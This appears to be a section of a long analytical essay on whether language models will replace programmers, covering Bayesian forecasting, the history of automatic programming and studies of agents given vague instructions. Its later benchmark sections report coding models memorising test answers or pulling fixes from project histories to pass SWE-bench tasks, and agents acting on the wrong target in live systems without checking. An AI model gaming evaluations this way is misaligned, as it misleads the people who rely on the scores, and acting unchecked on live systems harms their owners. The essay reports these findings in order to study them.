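The same applies to automatic programming. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a single obstacle made all six waves fail, and otherwise treats them as independent trials under Laplace's rule. Six failures were certain if the obstacle existed and had a 1 in 7 chance if it did not, so seeing them raises the probability of the obstacle to 7/8. If nothing important has changed since, the seventh wave can succeed only if there was no obstacle. That has a probability of 1/8, and Laplace's rule then gives a 1/8 chance of success after six failures, so the overall chance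 is 1.6%. If language models have removed the obstacle, the forecaster can return to a 50% chance in the 7/8 of cases where it existed and keep the 1/8 chance in the rest, for a total of about 45%.

So the same six failures are consistent with a chance of 2% or 45%, depending on what caused them and whether that cause remains. The main candidate for the cause is that somebody had to state exactly what the program should do. Counting the failures more carefully will not show whether language models have changed this.

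### Adding the direct evidence

A base rate is only the starting point for a forecast about language models, because there is also evidence about the models themselves. Bayes' rule combines the two. The forecaster converts the base rate to odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1/8 becomes odds of 1 to 7. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

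Suppose the performance of today's coding agents is 20 times as probable if they will replace most programmers as if they will not. The odds go from 1 to 7 to 20 to 7, or 74%. If the likelihood ratio is only 3, the odds become 3 to 7, or 30%. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. The likelihood ratios are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

| Starting chance | Failures counted | Before direct evidence | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 20 |
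|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | None | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 1/2 | Six with one shared cause | 33% | 60% | 91% |
| 1/2 | Six independent | 12.5% | 30% | 74% |
| 1/20 | None | 5% | 14% | 51% |
| 1/20 | Six with one shared cause | 4.8% | 13% | 50% |
| 1/20 | Six independent | 3.8% | 11% | 44% |

If a forecaster started at 1/2, six independent failures lower the final forecast by 45 points when the direct evidence is weak, but by only 21 when it is strong. If the forecaster started at 1/20, the failures never lower it by more than 7 points, while the difference between weak and strong evidence changes it by 33. A cautious forecaster should therefore spend much more time on the evidence about language models than on the history of automatic programming.

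The same evidence can have a high likelihood ratio for one claim and a low one for another. Agents now start a large share of GitHub's pull requests, which comes close to fulfilling the task claim. This is much weaker evidence for the replacement claim, because machines could write a large share of code whether or not they replace programmers, and the profession kept growing after compilers arrived. For the replacement claim, a ratio near 3 therefore seems easier to defend than one near 20.

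Optimists also need to check whether their evidence is independent. If three benchmark results were independent and each had a ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 27. But a model that does well on one coding benchmark usually does well on the others, so the three results together may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

### "This Time Isn't Different"

Hanson's best-known contribution to this debate, the post "This Time Isn't Different", is in effect an argument about likelihood ratios. Afflictor's *We Remain A Very Long Way From Being Able To Automate All Jobs* quotes it at length. Hanson was responding to the columnist David Brooks, who had repeated the claim that the current automation boom is different because hardware is cheaper, algorithms are better and there is more data. Hanson answers that the same was true of most earlier booms, when people also expected machines to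 put everyone out of work soon.

Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data are only weak evidence that the current wave will succeed if most of the failed waves had them too. Suppose five of the six earlier waves did. The probability of seeing these advantages in a wave that fails is then about 5/6. The probability of seeing them in a wave that succeeds can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 6/5, which would raise a forecast of 12.5% to less than 15%.

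In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson made the same objection to impressive demonstrations. He listed booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 1970s, and the 1990s, and said that in each, people had mainly pointed to machines doing things no machine had done before. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a large advance, but did not think it was out of line with the previous seventy years of computing. He had been through one of these booms himself. In a review for Reason of a book by Martin Ford, he recalled leaving graduate school in physics during the 1980s to spend nine years on AI research.

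He also explains why rapid progress in machines might displace workers only slowly. Jobs differ in how good a machine must be to replace the person doing them. If these thresholds are spread evenly across many powers of ten, even exponential improvement displaces only a few workers at a time. If they spanned twenty powers of ten and machines got ten times better each decade, machines would take over 5% of jobs per decade. But the even spread is an assumption about the whole economy. The thresholds for the parts of a programmer's job could lie close together, so programming could shrink quickly even if automation across the economy was slow.

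Hanson's own standard allows for this. In TechSpot's *This AI boom will also bust*, a repost of another of his essays, he argues that self-driving vehicles could displace most drivers within a few decades without exceeding the historical rate of automation. Automation would clearly exceed that rate only if another ten jobs of that size disappeared in the same period. Software work is a small part of the labour market, so it could disappear entirely and Hanson could still be right that this time is not different. Sceptics who cite him against the claim that AI will replace programmers are applying a thesis about all jobs to a single occupation.

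His argument is strongest against evidence stated in general terms, such as "the algorithms are better". It is weaker against specific achievements that no earlier wave had, such as an agent that works from a request in ordinary language, runs its own tests and fixes what fails. The forecaster then has to estimate how likely such an achievement would be if the prediction were false, and can't do so directly by counting cases from the earlier booms.

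### Resemblance and mechanism

Some critics reject the whole approach. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about whether AI could wipe out humanity, but its objection to Hanson's method applies equally to software. The post asks whether a single 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. Anyone answering would work out how much energy the bomb releases and what that energy does, rather than look up how fast past economies changed. The author argues that people know the economic trend is irrelevant here only because they have already thought about the mechanism, so they should base their answers on the mechanism in other cases too.

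Laplace used his rule of succession to estimate the chance of another sunrise from the number of past ones. As Arbital points out, the rule assumes that nobody has a prior reason to favour one frequency of sunrises over another. Anyone who knows how the sun works has such a reason, and counting past sunrises adds almost nothing to it.

Hanson had mentioned the long history of wrong predictions that AI would take over human work. The LessWrong post declines to treat this history as evidence, arguing that systems below human level reveal little about what happens above it. A commenter defends estimates based on history, arguing that they may look arbitrary but that the post offers no other basis for a rate and appeals only to uncertainty.

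The author concedes that past cases are useful for correcting a known bias, such as expecting to finish a project in a month when similar projects took a year. Forecasts that programmers will disappear look like another example. Enthusiasts made them in several decades, each time with a mechanism, such as compilers that accepted near-English or machines that reasoned in logic. The record of these forecasts therefore partly reflects how often plausible mechanisms fall short in practice, so a forecaster with a new one has reason to lower their confidence in it.

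How much to lower the forecast still depends on the choice of reference class. A forecaster could compare language models with the failed attempts to make programmers unnecessary, with the successful tools that took over one step of the work, or with machines that do the central task of a skilled occupation. The last class includes the electronic computer, which ended the job of the people who did calculations by hand. Each side can keep proposing the class that suits it, which a commenter on the LessWrong post calls "reference class tennis".

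Davidson's solution is to use several reference classes and weight each by its relevance. If a forecaster gives three-quarters of the weight to a class that implies 4% and a quarter to one that implies 40%, the combined estimate is 13%. But the weights have to be justified by how the technologies work. Putting language models in the same class as the logic machines of the 1980s makes sense only if whatever made those machines fail can also make language models fail.

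## Why earlier systems failed, and the case that language models differ

If the earlier failures share a cause, the most likely one is that each system replaced writing code with writing an exact specification, which took much of the skill people had hoped to do without. A small example can help us judge whether language models remove this obstacle or only hide it.

### What "remove duplicate customers" leaves out

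A sales manager wants a program that will "remove duplicate customers from this list". Anyone in the office would understand the request, but a programmer could not carry it out without answers to questions like these:

- Do two entries belong to the same customer if they share a name, an email address, a postal address, or some combination?
- Are "Jon Smith" and "John Smith" at one address the same person? What about a father and son with the same name, or a couple with one email address?
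- Which entry stays, the oldest, the newest or the fullest? If the program merges them, which of two phone numbers does it keep?
- If the customer accepted marketing emails in one entry and refused them in the other, which answer counts?
- What happens to unpaid invoices attached to the entry that goes?
- Does the program change the list itself, or make a cleaned copy that someone can compare with the original?

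The manager could answer most of these immediately if asked. The invoices are harder, because they may be in another system that the manager never uses. Nobody would think to state that the program must not delete every customer, but doing so would satisfy the request as written, because an empty list contains no duplicates.

A compiler cannot process the English sentence. A programmer has to answer every question it leaves open by writing code in a language such as Java, and the compiler translates that code whether or not the answers are good. If the programmer's rule compares only surnames, the finished program will delete all but one of the Smiths without an error message.

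Fourth-generation languages, which vendors promoted heavily around 1980, let the user state the result and leave the steps to the system. In SQL, a database language often counted among them, one line can list each combination of name and email address once, and the system works out how to sort and compare the entries. But the user who writes that line has decided, perhaps without noticing, that each combination is a separate customer. A customer entered once as Jon and once as John is still listed twice, and the invoices stay unchanged unless the user writes a rule for them.

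### Why a short request needs a knowledgeable listener

*Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) describes what Rich and Waters called the cocktail-party version of automatic programming, which they first set out in 1988. In this version, someone who knows only their own field writes a brief requirement, and a system with only programming knowledge turns it into an efficient program. The system would serve non-programmers, work in every field and need no human help. Rich and Waters thought no system could do all three.

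They explained why with the example of a company that needs new accounting software. A manager writes a short, vague requirement, which can be short only because it is incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent. An accounting expert expands it in accounting terms. A systems analyst, who must understand both accounting and software, turns the result into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. A person who knows nothing about programming never deals directly with a person who knows nothing about accounting. People can be brief only with a listener who knows the subject well enough to fill in what they leave out. A system meant for everyone would therefore need expert knowledge of every field, and in 1992 the two researchers saw no sign that AI was close to that.

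So developers gave up one of the three aims in each kind of system. Compilers worked in any field but required a programmer. Ordinary users could work directly with some program generators, but only within a narrow field. Assistants such as the Programmer's Apprentice left part of the work to a person.

Rich and Waters also argued that no one could avoid the problem by writing a complete requirement. For a cash machine, it would have to cover the layout of every screen, fraud inside the bank, and every possible failure of the telephone line. They compared requirements to contracts, which work only if both parties act in good faith, because there is no practical limit to what a person would have to write to constrain an adversary. A good system would have to aim for what the user meant by the request. Some systems of the time instead derived a program by proving that the specification could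 be met, a method that did not favour sensible programs over useless ones. Given the bare request about duplicates, such a system could have returned the empty list.

Rich and Waters give the example of a function that reads a number written in octal, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. Two English sentences describe the function, but the version in formal logic is a dense block of conditions, and they admit that it is far from obvious that those conditions pick out the right number. The English version leaves open whether the number may have a minus sign and what to do if it is too large for the computer. Such choices also affect one another. The function returns −1 for invalid input, so if the user later decides to allow minus signs, −1 could mean either an error or the number itself.

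In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, written in the late 1970s, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that switching to ordinary language would make things worse for people who blamed formal symbols for the difficulty of programming. He thought that changing how people communicate with a machine can increase the work for both, instead of just shifting it from one to the other. He valued formal texts because a few simple rules exclude many kinds of nonsense from them, and he pointed to mathematics, where symbols let schoolchildren do what had once required genius. He considered a native language natural mainly because people can easily use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

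The request about duplicates is a fair example because it sounds complete, but SQL would force the user to name the columns that must match. Dijkstra was comparing two ways of giving instructions, and a language model lets a person use both. The person writes the instruction in English, and the model produces a program in a formal language that someone can read and test. That answers his objection only if someone who understands the program reads it, or if the tests cover the cases that matter. He also suspected that machines taking instructions in ordinary language would be as difficult to make as to use, and he has turned out to be much closer to right about the difficulty of using them than about the difficulty of making them.

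### A system that took informal instructions in 1977

Systems that accept incomplete instructions predate language models. In *Informality in Program Specifications* (1977), Balzer, Goldman and Wile described a prototype that turned informal program descriptions into exact ones. They had studied real specifications written in English and found that the writers left out whatever a reader could recover from the context.

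The prototype listed the possible ways to complete each vague phrase, chose one and carried on. It then traced the resulting program with symbols in place of real data. If the program broke a rule that any sensible program follows, such as the rule that data must be produced before it is used, the prototype went back and tried another completion. If several completions passed, it could ask the user.

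One test used a description of software that sent messages to offices according to keywords in the text. The description left about 61 decisions open, including 18 missing objects and 22 incomplete references. For example, it called for replacing all line feeds with spaces but did not specify where, and the prototype inferred that this meant the text of the message being edited. The prototype got every decision right except one, where it sent the edited message instead of the original, which the writer had meant.

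In a second test, on scheduling a satellite channel, the prototype revealed that the specification lacked a method for calculating the length of each transmission. The manual the researchers took it from had the same gap.

These are impressive results for 1977, but the researchers had helped the prototype a great deal. They marked the grammar of each sentence with brackets by hand, and someone had to supply a description of the objects in the field, such as messages, offices and keys. They also warned that new examples kept exposing new problems, so nobody should assume the prototype would cope with another text of similar difficulty.

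In the customer list example, a system of this kind could probably have worked out that a duplicate involves two entries and that the program should remove one. But no rule about well-formed programs settles whether a father and son count as one customer, so the system would have had to query the user unless someone had already entered that fact about families.

### Brooks's arithmetic

Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, used the specification argument to set a limit on how much any tool could help. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divided the difficulty of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty lies in deciding what the software must do and working out the data, rules and algorithms that fit together to do it. Accidental difficulty comes from imperfect tools, such as an awkward language or a slow computer. Brooks credited high-level languages with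 at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but thought that such gains came from removing accidental difficulty and that each one left less of it to remove.

Suppose a share *a* of a project is accidental work, and a new tool makes that part *s* times faster. If the project used to take one year, the accidental part now takes *a*/*s* of a year and the rest still takes 1 − *a*. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

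1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

| Share of the work that the tool speeds up | That part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9/10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 19/20 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

If accidental work takes nine-tenths of a project's time, eliminating that work entirely would make the project ten times faster. Real tools only reduce the work, so a tenfold gain requires a larger share. For a tool that makes accidental work twenty times faster, the share has to be nearly 95%. Brooks believed that essential work already took most of the time, so he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

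*Let's talk about LLMs*, a programmer's blog post from April 2026, applies this to language models. It cites another guideline by Brooks, that five-sixths of the time on a software task is spent on things other than coding. If so, instant coding would make the work only 1.2 times faster. The post also quotes an example from the chief executive of the software company Tailscale, in which a model writes in 3 minutes what would have taken 30, but a colleague's review still takes 5 hours. The total time falls by only 8%, from 330 minutes to 303.

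The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the model speeding up only the coding. If it also drafts the specification, writes the tests and does part of the review, *a* is much larger than one-sixth. Brooks himself recommended quick prototypes as one way to reduce the essential work. He thought that clients do not know what they want and cannot specify a modern product correctly until they have tried some versions of it. A language model can produce a prototype in minutes. The sales manager who had never thought of the father and son may notice them immediately when shown a list of forty merged pairs.

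People may also give up some of their requirements. According to Brooks, the buyer of a $2 million computer in 1960 would pay another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, the buyer of a $50,000 machine changed the company's payroll procedures to fit a standard package. If a model's usual way of merging customers is adequate and nearly free, many companies may accept it even though they would have chosen something slightly different. Some of the essential work would then no longer be needed.

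Brooks's limit also concerns a tenfold gain, but the replacement claim could be true with a smaller one. If demand for software stayed the same, doubling productivity would halve the number of programmers needed.

### The case for a difference in kind

Brooks knew of systems that went directly from a problem to a program. Some generated sorting programs, and others chose methods for solving differential equations. These problems had few parameters, a library of known methods, and explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it hard even to imagine extending the approach to ordinary software.

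Supporters of language models can argue that training on vast amounts of text and code is the extension he could not imagine. The training material includes customer databases, complaints about lost invoices, advice on marketing consent, and programs written for the same purpose. Nobody has to prepare a description of the field, as Balzer and his colleagues did. The model's knowledge is uneven, but it covers far more fields than any team of analysts could.

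Unlike a fourth-generation language, a capable coding agent can take the manager's sentence and the list, examine the columns and choose a plausible rule. It might ignore capital letters in email addresses, treat close spellings of a name as a possible match, merge the entries and keep a marketing opt-out if either entry has one. It can write the result to a new file, run the program on the real data and, if a third of the customers are missing, investigate why. It can also list its assumptions and ask about the invoices.

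Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, gave ChatGPT one entry from his father's record of the family tree and, without explaining its codes, asked for a program to read it. The model correctly interpreted every field, including a line that used one number to identify a second child and another to identify the other parent. Jackson then asked for code to handle friends on a social network. The resulting program made friendship mutual, which he had not specified, and let users read their own posts, although his instructions gave access only to friends. The program strictly violated the specification but did what Jackson wanted, which makes it a very good example of the good faith that Rich and Waters asked for.

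They had also insisted that a system must hold a dialogue with the user and explain the assumptions it adds, so that the user can correct them. In their imagined exchange about octal numbers, the system points out that the result might exceed the largest number the computer can store, and the user tells it what to do in that case. Agents can now hold such conversations about almost any program.

Matt Welsh, who forecast the end of programming, goes further in Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*. He compares instructing a model to asking someone to pick up grapefruit at the shop, where nobody would list the steps. He adds that no one, not even a roomful of prize-winning computer scientists, could write a program to summarise an article, yet people get summaries from language models every day. In this second example, the model does the job itself instead of writing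 a program to do it. Nobody could have written an exact specification for tasks like that, so the demand for one disappears.

If this is right, language models are the first systems that need not sacrifice any of the three aims. The earlier failures would then share a cause that no longer applies, and a forecaster should give them little weight.

### Filling the gaps without a guarantee

Jackson does not draw that conclusion from his own experiments. People sometimes compare language models to compilers, which programmers also distrusted at first. He answers that programmers came to accept compilers because they are completely dependable. A compiler's input has one meaning, so one can define a correct translation and even prove that the compiler produces it. No such definition exists when a model fills in the missing parts of a vague request, and nothing guarantees that it will do so as the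 user expected.

He had first described the social network abstractly, as a graph with items attached to its nodes. When he wrote of a method that "connects a node n1 to a node n2", the model produced one-way friendships, in which one person could read the other's posts but not the reverse. When he wrote about connecting one node to another, the friendships became mutual. Few people would expect that change of wording to matter. The model also did much better once he used the word "friend", which suggests that it depends on prior exposure to the subject. Public text won't reveal a company's private conventions, such as using "-2" after a customer number to mark a second account that must stay separate, though an agent might find them in the company's files or ask.

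Human programmers offer no guarantee either. Balzer and colleagues wrote in 1977 that errors of interpretation would occur just as they do with human intermediaries, so users would need ways to discover and correct them. Companies have always dealt with fallible programmers through tests, reviews and backups, and they can do the same with fallible models.

This answer supports the task claim well, but it supports the replacement claim less well because the reviewers are mostly programmers. A manager who can't read the code has to judge the program by its output, and may not notice a missing invoice for months. How serious this is depends on how often models guess wrong and whether they ask in time, which experiments on vague instructions can measure. But Balzer and colleagues recognised that asking too many questions would cancel the advantage of brief instructions, and a manager who has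 to answer every question about duplicates has more or less written the specification.

### Whether mathematics rules it out

The computer scientist Hüttel raises a more ambitious objection, from the theory of computation. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* argues, against Welsh, that generating correct programs from specifications is too hard for any machine to do in general. Even some very simple versions of the task are PSPACE-complete, and most experts believe that any method guaranteed to solve every instance of such a problem takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the input. If each extra symbol doubles the work, a specification of 50 symbols could require about a million billion steps. Hüttel argues that writing specifications in English does not avoid this difficulty, because formal specification languages are in effect parts of English, so handling all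 of English is at least as hard as handling them.

These worst-case results show that no practical method is likely to solve every instance, but not that the programs people want are among the hard ones. Comparing every pair in a list of 10,000 customers takes about 50 million comparisons, which a laptop can do quickly. The hard part of that request is working out what it means, which complexity theory does not help with.

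The argument would also rule out human programmers. Nobody has a fast method that is certain to produce a correct program from any specification, yet people have written a great deal of useful software by breaking problems up, reusing what worked before, and accepting programs that are occasionally wrong. The stronger theorems of computability show that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it does what it should. Unless people can do something that no computer can, both limits apply to them too. To use these limits against language models alone, Hüttel would need to show that models cannot solve the ordinary problems that programmers solve, which the theorems do not show.

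His argument about correctness is stronger. Some methods of program synthesis guarantee that the result meets its specification, but they work only on small problems or in narrow fields. Language models imitate existing code without this guarantee. This is essentially Jackson's objection again, and it doesn't depend on PSPACE.

### Who decides what the program should do

Yellin (2023), in *The Premature Obituary of Programming*, argues against Welsh that computers will not replace human coding. His condition that a specification must be much easier to write than the program is a useful test. Written out exactly, the full set of answers about duplicate customers is about as long as a short program. The method saves little work if the manager has to supply all of those answers, but it saves nearly all the work if a model can sensibly supply most of them and the manager only has to correct two.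 Yellin and Welsh therefore disagree largely about how much people must spell out, an empirical question that neither could settle in 2023.

Even if a model always guessed correctly what a user meant, someone would still have to decide what the program should do. The MIT Press Reader's *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?* argues that nobody can replace the people who choose how a computer should behave. It also describes a small pilot study of how well English conveys a task. The researchers explained a problem about averages to one group, checked that the group understood it, and asked its members to explain it to a second group in their own words. Only about half of the second group could then do the task. People evidently also fail to convey tasks to each other in plain English, so some errors would remain however good the model became.

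*AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, a blog post from early 2025, argues that companies replacing developers with AI are repeating an old mistake. For decades, many companies tried to finish the specification before writing the code, and small misunderstandings grew at every stage. The post cites a 1995 industry survey in which almost a third of projects were canceled and only one in six finished on time and within budget. Developers later learned to take small steps and show users the result each time. But an agent can also work that way, and faster than a human team. The post acknowledges that AI used properly doesn't raise this problem, so its criticism applies to people who accept the first result without checking it.

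Someone other than a programmer can also decide what a program should do. The sales manager knows better than any programmer whether the two Smiths are father and son. Rich and Waters expected users to take over more of this work and become programmers of a kind, as spreadsheet users already had. Spreadsheets spared people from hiring a programmer, but maintaining a complicated spreadsheet over several years turned out to be very much like maintaining a program. If that happens again, fewer people could have the job title of programmer while the amount of programming rises.

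Programmers know which questions to ask. The manager can't decide what happens to the invoices without realising that the program affects them. If a model reliably raises such questions, it takes over part of what Brooks considered essential, and little of the old obstacle remains. If it does not, somebody with a programmer's training is still needed, as in every earlier wave. In the earlier calculation with a single shared obstacle, the chance of replacement was about 45% if language models had removed the obstacle and 2% if they had not. A forecaster who thinks the two possibilities equally likely would put the chance at about 23%, and good evidence on how models handle vague requests could raise or lower that figure considerably.

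## Experiments on vague and incomplete instructions

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how well models handle vague requests. They take programming tasks with known requirements, hide some of those requirements from an agent, and count how often it still produces a working program.

### Building software from a client's first message

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. Clients often begin with an incomplete request and explain the rest in conversation, so the researchers reconstructed the full requirements from recorded messages. They gave each agent an incomplete request and some project files. The agent could then question a simulated client, a second language model given the full requirements, with no limit on the number of rounds. It then had to build the software without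 further help, and it succeeded only if the program passed every test.

The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 of the 100 jobs, and the weakest completed 39. Li and colleagues also measured how often two of the lower-scoring models succeeded when they could not ask questions and when they had the complete requirements from the start.

| Model | Incomplete request only | After questioning the client | Complete requirements |
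|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column probably understates how well the agents would serve a real client. The tests run each program with a specific command and expect output in a specific format, but the incomplete request could omit these details. A program could therefore do everything the client wanted and still fail because it expected a different command.

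The improvement after questioning is still impressive. These agents worked from ordinary conversation on eight kinds of commercial software, whereas the 1977 prototype by Balzer and his colleagues needed far more manual preparation.

GPT-5.6 Luna failed 51 jobs after questioning the client and 25 when given complete requirements, so missing or misunderstood information accounts for roughly half of the 51 failures. Misunderstanding was probably the smaller cause, because the nine models wrongly described only 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Most of the additional failures seem to come from questions that the agents did not ask, or did not ask precisely enough.

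The experiment made the task easier for the agents in two ways. Their instructions told them to clarify critical details, and the simulated client knew every answer, with a third model checking each reply for accuracy. The sales manager with the duplicate customers, by contrast, might not know what happens to the unpaid invoices. Real clients also think of new requirements along the way. In the Upwork conversations where requirements emerged after the initial request, about 31% of those requirements came after the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that must ask all its questions before it starts building would miss any requirements the client thinks of only after seeing a first version, which is how Brooks expected clients to discover what they want.

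### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Agents do much worse on incomplete instructions when nobody tells them to ask clarifying questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of bug fixes, and found that models had difficulty telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they asked the user about an incomplete task, their performance improved by up to 74% compared with working without interaction.

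Those models are now old, but a test of much newer ones found a similar weakness. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer for simulated users, so it is only indirect evidence about programming. Most of the omissions occurred on tasks where the user wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole benchmark, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to the requirements.

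The answers weren't always helpful either. In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024. A real user could easily make the same mistake. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied 700 incomplete software tasks and found that performance often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew, as Balzer and his colleagues had feared.

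An agent that doesn't ask about unclear instructions has to guess, and some guesses are dangerous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave five agent set-ups, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, instructions for managing live computer systems. It kept the correct action the same and varied how clearly the instructions stated the aim, the target and the damage a mistake could do. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instructions left the target unclear. Hints about potential damage only weakly affected their behaviour, whereas a careful human administrator would check more often when a mistake could delete a customer database.

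Agents often miss local knowledge. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) tested three agents on how much of the information needed for a fix they had worked out before writing code. All three were best at identifying the purpose and scope of the request. Codex captured only 42% of the information it needed about how the project organises its code, and the same share of what it needed about the meaning of the data. The "-2" suffix in Jackson's example is knowledge of this kind.

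The agents' plans had a similar weakness. Claude Code identified 80% of the expected information about where to make a change and 65% about how to make it, but only 42% about the constraints on the change and how to verify it. Such a plan can lead to a plausible program in which the user sees no sign that a constraint is missing.

### How a bug report becomes a scored task

Many scores for coding agents come from tasks that nobody deliberately made vague. SWE-bench, released in 2023, pairs real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects with the pull requests that resolved them.

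The model receives the report and the project's code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, so they can detect damage to the rest of the project. The model's code has to pass all of them. Because some of the original tasks were unfair or unclear, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and in 2024 published the 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

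The tests make scoring easy and consistent, but they were written for one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a tool that draws diagrams of a program. A user complained that the diagrams left out some information about the program's data. The programmer who fixed the problem created a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests look for a function with that name, which doesn't appear in the complaint. A model could fix the diagrams perfectly and still fail because it chose another name or didn't need a new function.

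In another task, the original pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description given to models covered only one. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI looked for such flaws in the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and most of the flaws were of these two kinds:

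- Tests for 35.5% of the problems insisted on details of one particular solution.
- Tests for 18.8% checked for behaviour that the description never requested.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are sound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

If nobody could honestly solve those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The leading score was already 80.9%, so the benchmark could show little further improvement. But the audit also found a fault that raises scores. SWE-bench uses public code, which often ends up in training data. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning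 mentioned a setting added in a later version of the project. The tests required this setting, although the description did not.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated process with a final human check found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers who reviewed the flagged tasks put the figure at 34.1%. By either count, fewer than 80.3% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed some broken ones.

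Some tests were so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass, but these made up less than a tenth of the benchmark. Copying may explain some of the other successes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models found the solutions in the projects' records of past changes.

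OpenAI benefits if people blame failures on the tests, because it sells models that are scored on these benchmarks. But it also published evidence that its own model had memorised answers, and the examples of flawed tests are easy to check. These tests have a specification problem too, because an informal request has several correct answers and the person who writes the test has chosen one without telling the model. A test for "remove duplicate customers" that required the program to keep the oldest entry would fail every program that kept the most complete one. Since some recorded failures are reasonable readings of a vague request and some successes come from memorised answers, a forecaster can't correct for both just by adjusting the score up or down.

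### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than maintainers apply when deciding whether to accept a change to their project. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models, without telling them who or what wrote each one. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

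METR estimated that inconsistency by including 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these the second time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it.

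Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the project. Others worked but had poor code quality, for instance because they ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers want changes to follow those conventions, although no bug report states them. Newer models in the sample had fewer serious faults. The main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality.

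The results do not show that the models could not do acceptable work. METR points out that a human developer would normally get comments and try again, while the models had one attempt. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The 24-point gap may be quite different for today's agents on larger jobs, because the newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is from 2025 and the human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average.

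METR also gave the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one report. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's first audit, because the two measured different things. A test that would reject a correct solution is flawed even if every solution submitted so far has been wrong. OpenAI also looked only at problems that its model often failed, where flawed tests should be most common. Together, the two studies suggest that the tests are more often too lenient than too strict across the whole benchmark, but that the reverse is true for the problems that separate the best models.

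### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted measure of progress in coding agents, and they too depend on tasks that somebody can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long human experts take over each task, runs an agent on the tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. If *h* is the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve for a task of human length *t* amounts to

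odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^*k*

where *k* is a number that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon says nothing about how long the agent itself works, which is often much less than the human time.

The horizon for 80% success is much shorter than the one for 50%. In February 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%. These figures imply that *k* is about 0.53, so each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by about 30%. At 99% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of about nine seconds. The curve is not designed for such extremes, so that figure is not a literal estimate, but it illustrates how little one can infer from a 50% horizon about work that nobody will check.

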